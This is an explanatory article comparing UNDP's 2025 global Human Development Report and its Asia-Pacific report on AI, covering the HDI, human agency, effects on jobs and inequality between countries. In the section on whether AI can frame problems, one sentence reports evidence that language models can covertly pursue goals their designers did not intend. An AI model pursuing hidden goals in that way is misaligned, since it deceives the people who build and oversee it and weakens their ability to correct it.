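# UNDP's Human Development Report 2025, "A Matter of Choice", and its Asia-Pacific AI report, "The Next Great Divergence"

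## The two reports and how they are connected

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's development agency, works with governments, mostly in poorer countries, on poverty, public institutions and the environment. In most years since 1990, it has published the Human Development Report, a study of how people around the world are living.

In 2025, two parts of UNDP published reports on artificial intelligence (AI). The global report, *A Matter of Choice*, was that year's Human Development Report. Its central claim is that AI's effects on people's lives depend on what people decide to do with it. Seven months later, UNDP's Asia-Pacific bureau published *The Next Great Divergence*, which warns that AI may widen inequality between countries.

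The two claims are compatible, since people's choices still affect whether a preventable divergence happens. But "A Matter of Choice" emphasizes decisions and "The Next Great Divergence" emphasizes unequal starting points, so a government could have rather different worries after reading each one.

### Human development and how UNDP measures it

The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq started the Human Development Reports because he thought national income was a poor measure of how well people live. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2015* (2015) opens with the founding idea that development means enlarging people's choices, and that the richness of human lives matters more than the richness of economies. The 2025 global report restates this goal as people being able to live lives they value and have reason to value.

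The philosophy behind this comes largely from the Indian economist Amartya Sen, who worked with Haq. Sen asked what we should compare when we ask whether one person is better off than another. Income and possessions won't do, because people differ in what they can make of them. Give two people the same bicycle, and one rides to work while the other, who has a disability, leaves it in the shed. Happiness won't do either, since people get used to deprivation. Sen's answer was capability: what a person is actually able to do or be. Capability also differs from what the person ends up doing. Someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but only the first could have had dinner. (The "capability gap" in the regional report is a different use of the word. It means countries' unequal ability to gain from AI.)

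Nobody can observe a person's full set of options, so UNDP uses a rough substitute, the Human Development Index (HDI), which gives each country a score from 0 to 1 for health, education and income. Each indicator first becomes a fraction of the distance between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum:

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For health, the indicator is life expectancy at birth, on a scale from 20 to 85 years. Education averages two indices: the years of schooling a child starting school can expect (0 to 18) and the years that adults have had (0 to 15). For income, UNDP takes the logarithm of national income per head, adjusted for prices, between $100 and $75,000. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three results:

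HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

An imaginary country with a life expectancy of 72 years, 13 expected and 9 completed years of schooling, and an income of $15,000 per person would score 0.80 for health, 0.66 for education and 0.76 for income. Its HDI would be about 0.74, which UNDP classes as "high", one step below the "very high" group that begins at 0.800. For comparison, Schellekens, Zhu and Gasper (2025) give HDIs of 0.775 for East Asia and the Pacific and 0.672 for South Asia in *Is human development progress stagnating in Asia-Pacific?*

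The index uses the logarithm of income, so doubling income from $1,500 adds as much to the index as doubling it from $15,000. It combines its components with a geometric mean, so a country cannot fully make up for bad schools with high incomes.

The HDI is built from national averages, so a country where a few people live very well can score the same as one where most people live moderately well. UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI addresses this problem. A slide note in *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) explains that it scales down each of the three dimensions according to how unequally people within the country share it, then combines them as before. Neither index measures human agency, people's ability to set their own goals and act on them. Because agency is the global report's main subject, this gap helps explain why UNDP ran a survey for that report.

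### The global report

UNDP published the *Human Development Report 2025* on 6 May 2025. UNDP's Human Development Report Office wrote it under the economist Pedro Conceição, the office's director and the report's lead author. Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, and the economist Michael Spence co-chaired the report's advisory board, whose members included the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci.

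The office has editorial independence. In the acknowledgements, Conceição thanks Achim Steiner, then the head of UNDP, for having "scrupulously" protected it. The front matter also carries a disclaimer that the findings do not represent the official position of UNDP or of the states on its executive board. This disclaimer is less informative than the office's independence, because UNDP printed the same sentence in the regional report, which came from one of its own operational bureaus.

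"A Matter of Choice" draws on HDI statistics, the research literature, a survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, and signed contributions by outside researchers, whose opinions are not necessarily UNDP's. Conceição acknowledges that there was "no roadmap" for the work and that the result captures a particular moment.

"A Matter of Choice" has six chapters. The first covers how AI differs from earlier digital technology, and the second how it can strengthen or undermine human agency. The third covers life stages from early childhood to old age. The fourth is about the stories told about AI, with disability, care work and gender as its main cases. The fifth is about who controls the algorithms, the computing and the investment. The sixth proposes three areas for policy action. The first area is a "complementarity economy", in which people and AI mostly work together rather than compete.

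### The regional report

The Regional Bureau for Asia and the Pacific published its report on 2 December 2025. Kanni Wignaraja directs the bureau and Philip Schellekens is its chief economist. But the report's principal author was Michael Muthukrishna, a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025).

Under the report lie nine papers by independent experts, which the bureau collected in UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence Background Papers* (2025). They fall into three parts:

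| Part | Subjects of the papers |
|---|---|
| People | People missing from data; human security; climate; biodiversity |
| Economy | Productivity in agriculture, health, education and transport; the macroeconomy; online gig work in India and Indonesia |
| Governance | New ways of governing; public services |

Muthukrishna wrote the productivity paper with Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Other contributors include researchers at MIT, Tsinghua University and two Indian institutes. UNDP attributes the views in each paper to its authors, so a figure in a background paper is not necessarily a claim by the bureau.

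People, economy and governance are also the main report's three channels for AI's effects on development. In his launch presentation, Schellekens lists "dividends" and "disruptions" under each. He builds a five-step argument around the channels: the debate needs reframing, AI is arriving in a very unequal world, it affects development through the three channels, countries will feel those effects unevenly, and policy can still push towards convergence, meaning narrower gaps between countries.

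It is hard to tell whether *The Next Great Divergence* is a Regional Human Development Report. The bureau's previous major report, *Making Our Future* (2023), was one. It has "2024 Regional Human Development Report" on its cover, and the Human Development Report Office lists it in its library as the Asia-Pacific report for that year. Bureau staff prepared it, with Schellekens as lead author.

UNDP describes *The Next Great Divergence* in different ways. On its publication page, UNDP calls it a "flagship report". Ramla Khalidi, who heads UNDP's office in Viet Nam, presented it as the "Regional Human Development Report for Asia–Pacific" (Khalidi (2025), in *Viet Nam launch of the Regional Human Development Report*). Two months later, Kyoko Yokosuka, UNDP's Resident Representative in Nepal, called it a "regional report on AI" (Yokosuka (2026), in *UNDP Nepal Resident Representative Kyoko Yokosuka's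 speech at the Nepal launch*).

"Flagship report" is the safer description because the bureau used it for its own publication, and a speech in Hanoi doesn't confer a formal status. Whatever its status, the report's approach is related to that of the Human Development Report. Schellekens lists "human development as a lens" first among its principles.

The reports differ more clearly in purpose than in label. Conceição's office writes for a worldwide public and runs no country programmes. The bureau does run country programmes, and in UNDP's *Racing Ahead or Left Behind* (2025), a post of 22 November announcing its report, it called on its own teams to turn the findings into "a new generation of programmes".

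### What connects them

UNDP stated the link most plainly in that same post, writing that the regional report builds on the global report's findings and grounds them in conditions in the region. The bureau repeated the point in the foreword to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), which calls the global report a "landmark" and quotes its line that AI's potential "depends on our choices". Khalidi told her audience that the regional report brings the global debate to Asia and the Pacific.

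There is no reason to doubt that the bureau meant "The Next Great Divergence" as a sequel to "A Matter of Choice", but it is less clear how much the second report took from the first. The post names no particular finding, and the sentence in the foreword expresses an attitude towards AI that a reader could accept while disagreeing with Conceição's team about jobs, agency or almost anything else.

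The acknowledgements of the global report show some personal connections between the two reports. Conceição thanks about fifty people, including Muthukrishna, for data, written contributions or reviews of draft chapters. Schellekens and Wignaraja appear in a long list of UNDP colleagues who gave advice and input or organised consultations. Two names from the background papers, Shen Zhou and Zheng Liang, also appear among the experts the office consulted, the second as "Liang Zheng".

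This is good evidence that the leaders of the regional project had some contact with the global project before its report came out, but weak evidence that either project influenced the other. The lists do not record what anyone contributed, and thanks of this kind are routine inside UNDP. Schellekens, for example, had thanked Conceição two years earlier for feedback on *Making Our Future*. The lists also do not show that Conceição's office reviewed or endorsed the regional report.

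The ideas behind both 2025 titles had already appeared together in one paragraph of the 2019 Human Development Report. Its chapter *Technology's potential for divergence and convergence* opens with the question of whether new technology will increase inequality, and the answer that "the choice is ours". A few lines later it refers to the Great Divergence, the split in fortunes between the societies that industrialised and the many that did not. Where the two 2025 reports share an idea, the bureau may have taken it from the global report of May 2025, but it may equally have drawn on UNDP's earlier writing.

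### Four changes of emphasis

In his presentation Schellekens asks for four changes in the conversation about AI and development. He wants to move

- from "hysteria and hype" to balance and evidence,
- from productivity and growth to a more holistic, human-centred view,
- from inequality within countries to inequality between them, and
- from "cookie-cutter solutions" to principles and actions that fit the context.

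He is criticizing the public debate and does not accuse the global report of any of these faults. But if the regional report is a sequel, readers can fairly ask which of the changes Conceição's team had already made.

*A Matter of Choice* had already made the human-centred argument, which has been the point of Human Development Reports since 1990. If anything, the regional bureau gives growth more prominence. Near the top of its press release, UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), are an estimated 2 percentage points of extra annual GDP growth and nearly $1 trillion for the economies of Southeast Asia. The regional report does broaden the treatment of government. The global report's chapter on power is mostly about algorithms, technology firms and rivalry between states, whereas the regional report gives a third of its framework to how governments themselves use AI. Its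 cases include Traffy Fondue, a Bangkok platform that has processed nearly 600,000 reports from citizens.

The complaint about hype had also appeared earlier, in the global report. Steiner objects in the foreword to debates that fixate on distant utopias and dystopias, and Conceição's team warn that people who believe AI hype lose agency. Schellekens makes the point with historical examples. Thomas Edison expected motion pictures to make books obsolete, and Socrates feared that writing would ruin memory.

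The two teams disagree about what should replace the hype. Conceição's team call prediction "self-defeating" and would rather ask which choices are available. Schellekens presents a range of productivity forecasts, stresses how far apart they are, and then discusses what is likely. His approach seems more useful to a finance ministry, because a government that has to decide now whether to build a power station or train ten thousand teachers needs some view of the future, even a bad one.

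"A Matter of Choice" only partly accounts for context. It discusses how AI's possibilities depend on "who, where, when and how", and its examples range from students to older people, but its three areas of action are the same for every country. "The Next Great Divergence" sorts its advice by country capacity, time horizon and sector, which is a real addition, at least in principle.

The regional report's best claim to novelty is on inequality between countries, although the global report also covered the subject. Conceição's team found that the HDI gap between the top and bottom groups of countries had widened for four years running, after shrinking for decades. They charted the flow of AI investment to the United States and of AI talent to rich countries, and warned of "possibly wider economic divergence in the coming decades".

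The global report's overview, though, warns only in half a sentence that divergence may follow if policies fail to make AI complement people's work. Schellekens instead treats divergence as the default, because countries differ so much in their readiness for AI and their exposure to its harms that the forces driving them apart will probably dominate unless governments act.

The bureau already had this in mind on 15 May 2025, nine days after the global report appeared, when Schellekens and colleagues published a short, mostly approving summary of the report for Asia-Pacific readers. In the last paragraph, they warned that rich countries might collect most of AI's benefits while its disruptions hit poorer countries harder. They found this risk more worrying than gaps within countries and "less studied so far".

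## Human agency: who gets to choose, and what AI means for work

If AI's effects depend on people's choices, it matters who chooses. The global report focuses mostly on individuals' choices and the regional report on governments'. At work, the employer often makes the choice.

### Agency in the global report

UNDP follows Sen in pairing capability with agency, the power to use one's options to pursue one's own goals and values. A woman has options but little agency if there are three clinics nearby and her husband decides which one she visits.

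Handing a decision to a machine can increase people's agency. Few people want to study raw weather data, and a farmer with a good forecast has more control over her harvest than one without. But suppose a machine classifies people as combatants or civilians from their behaviour. Nobody can know whether carrying a backpack or leaving the house at night will get them classified as a combatant, so everyone the machine monitors becomes less free. "A Matter of Choice" concludes that we should ask whether handing over a decision expands or shrinks people's agency, rather than whether the machine can make it.

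The reports then argue that people's choices determine what AI does, starting with the claim that technology does not fix outcomes. One forecast from 2016 was that AI would make radiologists disappear within a decade, but in 2025 there was a global shortage of them. AI could read scans but could not do the rest of the job, and it created new work because someone had to interpret its recommendations. Automation also has to make economic sense for businesses. One study found that 36 percent of US private-sector jobs were exposed to automation through computer vision, but that automating them made economic sense for only 8 percent.

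Conceição's team next argue that people are more than the tasks they perform. Passing a medical exam is different from treating a frightened patient, and code is only the visible result of a long negotiation about what users need. They add that AI cannot take responsibility for a decision or work out what the problem is in the first place. They conclude that whether AI helps people or sidelines them depends on how it is designed and used. They grant that an economy with no valuable work left for humans is theoretically possible, but insist that it "would be a choice, not something inevitable".

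The first step is convincing, but firms can each make a choice and together produce a result that none of them wanted. This may happen when firms replace their staff because their rivals have done so, a result the staff would certainly have voted against. "A Matter of Choice" acknowledges that firms will play a central role and that "the few or the many" may do the choosing, but its slogan about "our choices" is much less careful.

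### What the survey can show

UNDP ran its 21-country survey between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly by randomised telephone polling. The countries hold 63 percent of the world's population. Interviewers asked people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how much freedom of choice and control they felt they had over how their lives turned out. They also asked how much people expected to have in five years, as digital technologies, including AI, became more integrated into daily life. The table gives the share who answered 8 or higher.

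| HDI group | High control today | High control expected in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| High | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| Very high | 45.4% | 32.1% |

UNDP suggests that greater exposure to AI may explain the 13-point drop in very high HDI countries, but says the causes are unclear. The survey provides little support for this explanation, because average use of AI for education, health and work in the previous month was lower in very high HDI countries (19.0 percent) than in high HDI countries (23.6 percent), where people expected no loss of control.

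Age may explain part of the drop. Older respondents expected to lose more control than younger ones did, and very high HDI countries tend to have older populations. The question also doesn't separate the effects of technology from those of getting five years older, so a 75-year-old who expects less control at 80 may be thinking about her health.

Sixty-one percent of respondents expected AI to augment work, 51 percent expected it to automate work, and nearly four in ten expected both. If these shares all describe the same respondents, only about a fifth expected augmentation alone and about one in eight expected automation alone.

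These expectations are weak evidence of what will happen. Workers know their jobs well, but they don't usually decide whether their employer buys software to help them or to replace them. UNDP found that people who used AI more were more confident that it would raise their productivity, but people who find a tool useful will also use it more. And someone can be right about becoming more productive and still lose their job. The forecast about radiologists is another reason for caution, since it failed even though it concerned a single, well-understood occupation.

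The survey is better evidence of people's hopes and fears. About two-thirds of respondents in countries outside the very high HDI group expected to use AI for education, health and work within a year, so governments there face high expectations that they may well fail to meet.

### From persons to countries

In the regional report, governments usually make the choices. Schellekens writes that policymakers "have a window to steer AI toward convergence". In the bureau's preview, UNDP describes countries as runners, some sprinting ahead and others stuck at the starting line. In UNDP's press release, Wignaraja speaks of "those shaping AI and those being shaped by it".

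This shift makes sense because a villager without electricity cannot choose how to use a chatbot, however strong her sense of agency, and she cannot build a power grid. In *Seeing Around the Bend*, which also draws on the global report, UNDP asks who shapes the terms on which AI enters economies and institutions. Most people in poor countries have almost no influence over those terms, and their governments have only some.

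The bureau also considers individuals. At the Bangkok launch, Wignaraja said the central question was how AI affects the most vulnerable person, who in most of the region's countries is a young woman. "If you protect her, you protect the entire population," she said (UNDP, *Experts call for people-first AI strategies*, 2025). This is humane, but it treats the young woman as someone to protect, whereas Conceição's team want her to make her own decisions.

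Schellekens's policy principles include "participation and collective voice in governance". Schellekens also asks even countries with little capacity to provide "simple redress", and wants public services to track errors and appeals. CADE's *AI and inequality*, a civil-society summary of the regional report, also highlights ways to appeal against AI-influenced decisions.

### A refused welfare payment

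One harm listed on Schellekens's slides is automated systems denying people welfare benefits without clear reasons or a way to appeal. For example, such a system might refuse a widow's pension claim because two government databases spell her name differently.

The widow loses the money and some of what she could have done with it, such as seeing a doctor. She also loses agency, because she cannot correct an error nobody has explained to her and has nobody to persuade.

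The official at the counter loses the power to fix the mistake, and perhaps the knowledge to explain it, but may still have to sign the letter. UNDP describes a similar problem with judges who use software to predict reoffending. The judge formally decides, but the judge's freedom to disagree with the score depends on how strongly law, custom or convenience favours following it.

How much the state loses depends on who controls the system. If a foreign company supplied the software and the ministry cannot audit it, the ministry cannot find out how many other widows the system has refused, or why. The ministry's eligibility rules are still law, but it no longer fully controls how they are applied.

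National control over AI does not always protect the widow. A government could build its own system, understand every line of it, and still refuse her without giving a reason. She would be much better off under a government that rented foreign software but let a local official overrule it within a week. In this case the right of appeal matters more than who owns the software, so the global report's focus on the person is the better place to start. But an appeal works only if somebody can find out what went wrong, and Schellekens is right to worry that a poorer administration may have nobody who can.

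Governments can still use computers in welfare. Togo used AI during the Covid-19 pandemic to identify the people most likely to benefit from financial help. Conceição's team recommend automating rarely, verifying often, and allowing time for people to check a decision before it takes effect. In the widow's case, an official would look at the two spellings before the refusal was sent.

### The complementarity economy and so-so AI

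UNDP wants a "complementarity economy", in which AI would make scarce expertise easier to obtain and people would find new work explaining AI's output, adapting systems to particular uses and keeping organisations up to date with them.

The opposite is what the economist Daron Acemoğlu calls "so-so AI", which replaces workers without raising productivity much. Suppose a company pays $2.00 in wages for every customer query its staff resolve, and a chatbot can do the same for $1.90. Switching saves the company only 10 cents per query, while the staff lose $2.00 in wages until they find other work. If the chatbot cost 20 cents instead, the company would save $1.80 per query, leaving much more money for lower prices, new jobs or compensation.

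The idea of so-so AI helps explain how a profitable decision can do a lot of harm for very little benefit. But a government that guarded only against so-so AI would have no reason to object when productive AI replaces workers. The 20-cent chatbot is productive, and it takes away the same job as the $1.90 one. As AI gets better and cheaper, more of the replacements will be of this kind. UNDP acknowledges that automation tends to hurt incumbent workers even when the economy as a whole is better off.

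"A Matter of Choice" does cite some evidence that firms preferred to use AI to complement workers. In one survey, about a quarter of US firms using AI did so partly to replace tasks done by workers, while two-thirds were not trying to. But these answers reflect the AI available at the time, and firms' plans may change as replacement gets cheaper.

### Call centres

The two reports seem to disagree most directly about call centres. "A Matter of Choice" cites Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who measured how many customer problems call-centre agents resolved per hour after their company gave them AI. The newest and least skilled agents improved most, while the most experienced showed no detectable improvement. "The Next Great Divergence" lists call centres as an example of routine cognitive work with high exposure to displacement.

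Both can be right, because output per worker can rise while the number of workers falls. An imaginary call centre that receives 1,000 queries an hour needs 500 agents if each resolves two an hour. If AI raises that rate to 2.5, the centre needs only 400. The remaining agents are more productive, but 100 people are out of work. To keep all 500, the centre would need 25 percent more queries.

According to UNDP, Saksil Segkhonthod, an expert from Thailand's electronic development agency, told the audience at the Bangkok launch that "AI won't replace you, but people who use AI will replace you". That fairly describes what happened to the 100 agents.

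The risk is greater in countries that run call centres for foreign companies. UNDP explains that automation in rich countries gave manufacturers less reason to look for cheap labour abroad. A London bank could likewise use AI to replace its call centre in Manila, and the Filipino staff would have no say in the decision, however skilled they were.

The global team's own framework also suggests that AI will displace workers. The team expects AI to automate low-stakes tasks and to need human evaluation for the rest. Resetting a password is clearly a low-stakes task. So although the call-centre study is good evidence that AI can help new staff, it does little to show that employers will keep needing as many of them. The team itself says nobody knows whether such gains will last or spread to more complex jobs.

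### Women and young workers

Economists call a job "exposed" when AI could do a meaningful share of its tasks, whether or not employers use it to do them. According to Global Issues' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), a UN study found that 34 percent of jobs in high-income countries were in occupations exposed to generative AI, compared with 11 percent in low-income countries. The researchers expected AI to transform jobs more often than replace them, but warned that lower exposure does not mean lower risk.

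Schellekens reports that about 4.7 percent of women's jobs in a recent sample were highly exposed to automation, compared with 2.4 percent of men's. Much of the difference comes from clerical work, where women hold many of the jobs. More than 95 percent of women's jobs in the sample were not highly exposed, so "nearly twice as exposed" is accurate but sounds more alarming than the figures are.

Schellekens cites a fall of about 5 percent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. In his slides, he attributes the pattern to research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) and warns that it rests on US data, though he adds that it holds more widely. He omits the warning from his later article. The warning matters because American employers are a poor guide to a country like India, where an estimated 88 percent of jobs are informal, according to Schellekens's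 bureau.

Schellekens takes the fall as a sign that AI is reducing entry-level openings. It could have other causes, but if he is right, the global report may have been too optimistic about beginners. UNDP cited evidence that firms investing more in AI had a growing share of junior staff, but the later American findings suggest the opposite. AI can help new employees learn faster while also giving employers less reason to hire them. At the Bangkok launch, Urvashi Aneja, founder of India's Digital Futures Lab, raised a longer-term danger, since entry-level jobs are also how people learn a profession.

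### Can AI frame problems?

"A Matter of Choice" argues that people will remain necessary, largely on the premise that AI cannot frame problems. The philosopher Johannes Jaeger defends this premise most fully in a signed essay, "Humans have agency, algorithms do not". The essay gives his own view, but UNDP repeats the premise in the main text.

Jaeger argues that intelligence involves deciding which problems are relevant as well as solving them. Things are relevant only to a being with something at stake, and living things have something at stake because they die unless they constantly maintain and rebuild themselves. An algorithm does not maintain itself and cannot die, so nothing is relevant to it, and people must always define its problems.

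The report's statements about whether AI has agency are hard to reconcile. Jaeger calls talk of AI agents "grossly misleading" and considers the systems sophisticated tools, but chapter 2 recommends viewing AI "not as tools of human development but as agents". The report also says that AI cannot act on its own behalf, but a few pages later a box in chapter 1 cites evidence that language models can covertly pursue goals their designers did not intend.

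AI can do surprising things without choosing the problem. UNDP describes models that taught themselves chess and made moves that no human was recorded as having played. Top players then learned from those moves. People had still chosen the game and its rules, as Jaeger would expect.

But solving a hard problem includes working out which smaller questions are worth asking. An AI that proves a difficult theorem on its own has therefore done some framing, even if a person chose the theorem.

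"A Matter of Choice" lists many things that language models did badly at the time, such as counting words or reversing a list. But later models may not have these weaknesses, and Jaeger's argument works only if there is something that models can never do.

He could reply that he meant something deeper, and that no theorem shows that anything matters to the machine. That may be true, but then workers can take little comfort from the premise, because a machine doesn't need to fear death to be useful to an employer as a research assistant.

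The global report also argues that even an AI better than any individual at every task would be no match for humanity's collective intelligence. It points out that small groups of radiologists can do far better than the best single radiologist. That may be so, but an employer compares AI with the staff it would replace, so a chatbot can take over a call centre without surpassing humanity's collective intelligence.

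Much of the argument holds even if the premise is wrong. People and institutions still decide where to use AI. Someone must still be responsible when a pension is refused, because the claimant cannot hold software to account. Patients may still prefer a human doctor, and people may still value making their own decisions even when a machine would make better ones.

The idea that AI is naturally better at helping people than at replacing them holds up less well. Without it, governments and firms would have to build a complementarity economy deliberately, even when replacing people was cheaper and worked well. The widow's right to have a person review her claim would have to rest on what the state owes her, regardless of what the machine can do.

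## Inequality between countries: why AI might widen it

Building a complementarity economy takes money, electricity and competent officials, and some governments have far more of these than others. UNDP's Asia-Pacific bureau expects AI to benefit the better-equipped countries most and harm the others most. When it gave this warning, the poorest countries were already falling behind for reasons that had little to do with AI.

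### The gap before AI

Conceição's team found that the HDI gap between very high and low HDI countries had been widening for four years. UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), a statistical table from the global report, gives the averages for 2023:

| | Very high HDI countries | Low HDI countries |
|---|---|---|
| HDI | 0.914 | 0.515 |
| Life expectancy | 80.0 years | 65.0 years |
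| Schooling that adults have had | 12.5 years | 4.0 years |
| National income per person, adjusted for prices | $53,014 | $3,007 |

That puts the gap at 0.399. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. UNDP also projects a shortfall about 2.5 times as large in the least developed countries as in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. This shortfall is a different measure from the 0.399 gap and covers different groups, but it also suggests that the poorest countries are losing ground.

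Updates to the gap between the very high and low HDI groups will have to account for changes in which countries belong to each. Shen (2026) reports in *China enters very high human development group* that China's HDI reached 0.813 in 2025, making it the first country to climb from the low group to the very high one. China has 1.4 billion people and scores well below the very high group's 2023 average. Unless statisticians keep the membership fixed, adding China will lower that average and make the gap look smaller, even if life in low-HDI countries such as Chad does not improve.

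AI probably caused almost none of the widening. The gap started to grow around 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI's effects would also show up slowly in the HDI, because life expectancy and adults' schooling usually change over decades. UNDP doesn't list AI among the causes in *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, its press release for the 2026 report, which blames conflict, food insecurity and climate volatility. Shalal (2026), in *UN report shows historic low in progress on human development*, doesn't list AI either, but adds that donors had cut aid to poor countries by nearly a third in two years.

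Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025) quotes Schellekens telling journalists that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" after fifty years of convergence. UNDP's own measure doesn't fit the bureau's presentation of its report well, because it shows that convergence between the top and bottom groups had stopped before AI could have been the cause.

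Schellekens is more careful in his slides, where he says the Great Convergence "was only great for some" and that AI may amplify existing inequality. This claim could be true even if the gap was widening anyway, but it is harder to test because that requires estimating how wide the gap would have been without AI.

Also, only two of the 26 countries in the low HDI group, Pakistan and Afghanistan, are in the bureau's region, and most of the others are in Africa. So although the HDI gap shows that convergence can stop, it gives little evidence about whether convergence has stopped in Asia.

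### What counts as a wider gap

Suppose a rich country has an income of $50,000 per person and a poor one has $5,000. Over a decade, both incomes grow by 20 percent, to $60,000 and $6,000. The rich country is still ten times as rich, so the relative gap has not changed, but the absolute gap has grown from $45,000 to $54,000. To keep the gap at $45,000, the poor country would have had to triple its income to $15,000.

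Economists usually measure convergence by the relative gap. The HDI uses the logarithm of income, so it would also show little change in this example. But the absolute gap matters for AI because an advanced computer chip costs roughly the same in dollars in poor and rich countries. Even if AI raised incomes by the same percentage everywhere, poor countries would fall further behind in the number of chips they could afford.

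The bureau fears something worse, which is that AI will help richer countries more even in percentage terms.

### The argument for a Next Great Divergence

"The Next Great Divergence" takes its title from the gap that opened between countries in the nineteenth century. In 1800, Schellekens writes, most countries were poor, life expectancy was below 40, literacy rarely exceeded 12 percent, and there was almost no income gap between regions. By 1900 the industrialised powers were far richer and their people lived much longer. He thinks AI may play a similar role to the steam engine.

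Historians still argue about how much of the Great Divergence came from machines and how much from coal, empire or institutions. The starting point also differs, because countries were almost equally poor in 1800, whereas today rich countries have a head start and poor ones have more to copy. Wignaraja drew the pessimistic conclusion at the Bangkok launch. According to UNDP, she said countries could not rely on "the same triggers or the same pace of catch-up" as before.

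The argument can do without the analogy. It has three premises:

1. Countries gain from AI to the extent that they are ready to use it. The bureau calls their unequal readiness the capability gap.
2. AI does more harm in countries that cannot protect people from it. This is the vulnerability gap.
3. Richer countries tend to be both readier and better protected.

If all three are true, AI will tend to help rich countries more and hurt poor countries more, and inequality between them will grow unless governments act.

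The capability gap compares countries, so it can miss differences in capability in Sen's sense, which is what a person is able to do. A country can have excellent data centres while a woman in one of its villages has no phone and can do nothing new. In South Asia, women are up to 40 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone. Conversely, a farmer in a badly prepared country can get a better flood warning by text message.

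Schellekens applies both gaps to each of his three channels:

| | Capability gap | Vulnerability gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | Richer countries quickly improve health and skills with AI, while poorer ones adopt it in fragments | Poorer countries lack data registries, so social protection may miss the people who need it most |
| Economy | Leading economies capture the productivity gains, while latecomers lack the digital infrastructure to take part | Rich countries can pay for retraining, while Viet Nam and the Philippines may lose jobs without the budget to cushion the loss |
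| Governance | Advanced governments notice and answer people's needs faster, while weaker administrations fail to modernise and lose legitimacy | Countries with weak regulation come to depend on foreign systems they cannot audit |

The economic argument is the most convincing. Schellekens puts AI's productivity gains at 3 to 5 percent in finance and under 1 percent in agriculture, so a country that depends on farming would gain less than one that depends on finance, even if both had perfect internet access.

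AI may also close off manufacturing for export, the route by which poorer countries used to catch up. "A Matter of Choice" warns that creating jobs and reducing poverty this way is getting harder, partly because of automation. If AI does close it off, convergence could end and the poorest countries could stay poor, even if AI doesn't directly harm anyone there.

The claim about legitimacy is more speculative. A digital service in Singapore has cut the time new parents spend on paperwork from about 120 minutes to 15. It isn't obvious that this makes Nepal's government lose legitimacy, since few Nepalis compare their paperwork with Singapore's.

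Schellekens also warns that data centres may use nearly three times as much electricity by 2030. He fears that countries with fragile, fossil-fuelled grids will host "data farms" that pollute locally while the money goes elsewhere. This is in tension with the complaint that poor countries have too little computing power, although a country could host other people's computers and have few of its own.

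### Are poor countries more vulnerable?

The World Bank found in 2026 that jobs in rich countries are more exposed to automation. The earlier UN study of generative AI found a similar pattern. In a country where most people farm by hand, chatbots threaten few jobs.

The harm AI does to a country depends on how exposed its jobs are as well as how well it can protect its workers. The countries in most danger may therefore be neither the richest nor the poorest, but those with enough office work for AI to replace and too little money to help the people who lose their jobs. Viet Nam and the Philippines, the two countries Schellekens names, fit this description much better than Afghanistan does.

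The bureau could reply that low exposure is also a disadvantage, because if AI can do very little of a farmer's work, it probably can't make her much more productive either. The World Bank's finding therefore strengthens the case for a capability gap, even though it weakens the case for a vulnerability gap in jobs.

### What the readiness figures measure

Schellekens bases the claim that AI readiness follows income mainly on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index for 2023, on which high-income countries score far higher than low-income ones. In a summary of the Asia-Pacific report, Schellekens puts AI readiness above 70 percent in the region's advanced economies and below 20 percent in its fragile states.

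The IMF's index combines measures of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Rich countries had more of all these long before AI became a concern, so one would expect the index to follow income. A high score means that a country is well equipped for AI, but does not show that it has gained anything from AI yet.

Schellekens also points out that incomes in Singapore are nearly 200 times those in Afghanistan. But UNDP's HDI table, which adjusts for prices, gives national incomes per person of $111,239 and $1,972, a ratio of about 56. The larger ratio probably uses market exchange rates, which better reflect what each country can import, including chips. The price-adjusted ratio is a better measure of how people live. Both ratios compare the two ends of the range in Asia and the Pacific, and Afghanistan has been through decades of war.

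About a quarter of people in Asia-Pacific are offline and can't use a chatbot at all. Schellekens reports that only about a quarter of people in the region's towns and cities, and under a fifth in the countryside, can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet. Later in the same article, he describes the rural figure as the share of people capable of "basic digital tasks", which is too broad. Plenty of people who have never opened a spreadsheet can send a voice message, and talking to a chatbot takes little more skill than that. The spreadsheet figure is more relevant to office work, where people need to check what AI produces.

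The bureau's best-known estimate, 2 percentage points of extra annual growth, is of little use for judging divergence because it covers the region as a whole. It is also uncertain. In his slides, Schellekens says AI could add "2%+" to growth, then compares forecasts under a heading where he acknowledges "huge uncertainty" about their size.

In an extreme case, Singapore would get the extra 2 points of growth every year for a decade, Afghanistan would get none, and the two would otherwise grow at the same rate. The price-adjusted ratio between their incomes would then rise from 56 to about 68. That would be a serious change in ten years, but most of the resulting inequality already exists today. A second Great Divergence would need a larger effect or more time. A larger effect is quite possible, since the forecasts on the slide come from a 2024 paper and AI has improved a great deal since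 then.

### Who makes AI

"The Next Great Divergence" mostly examines which countries are ready to use AI, while "A Matter of Choice" also examines who supplies it. The latter names computing power, data and talent as the three key inputs, and warns that some are highly concentrated. UNDP writes that "only a handful of voices wield power over and through AI". Organisations in the United States developed most of today's large-scale models, followed by those in China and the United Kingdom.

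For a small country, the diagnosis in "A Matter of Choice" is in one respect bleaker than the one in "The Next Great Divergence". A government can do a lot about poor readiness by building power lines and training teachers, but these measures can't end its dependence on a few foreign suppliers, who might raise their prices or withdraw their services.

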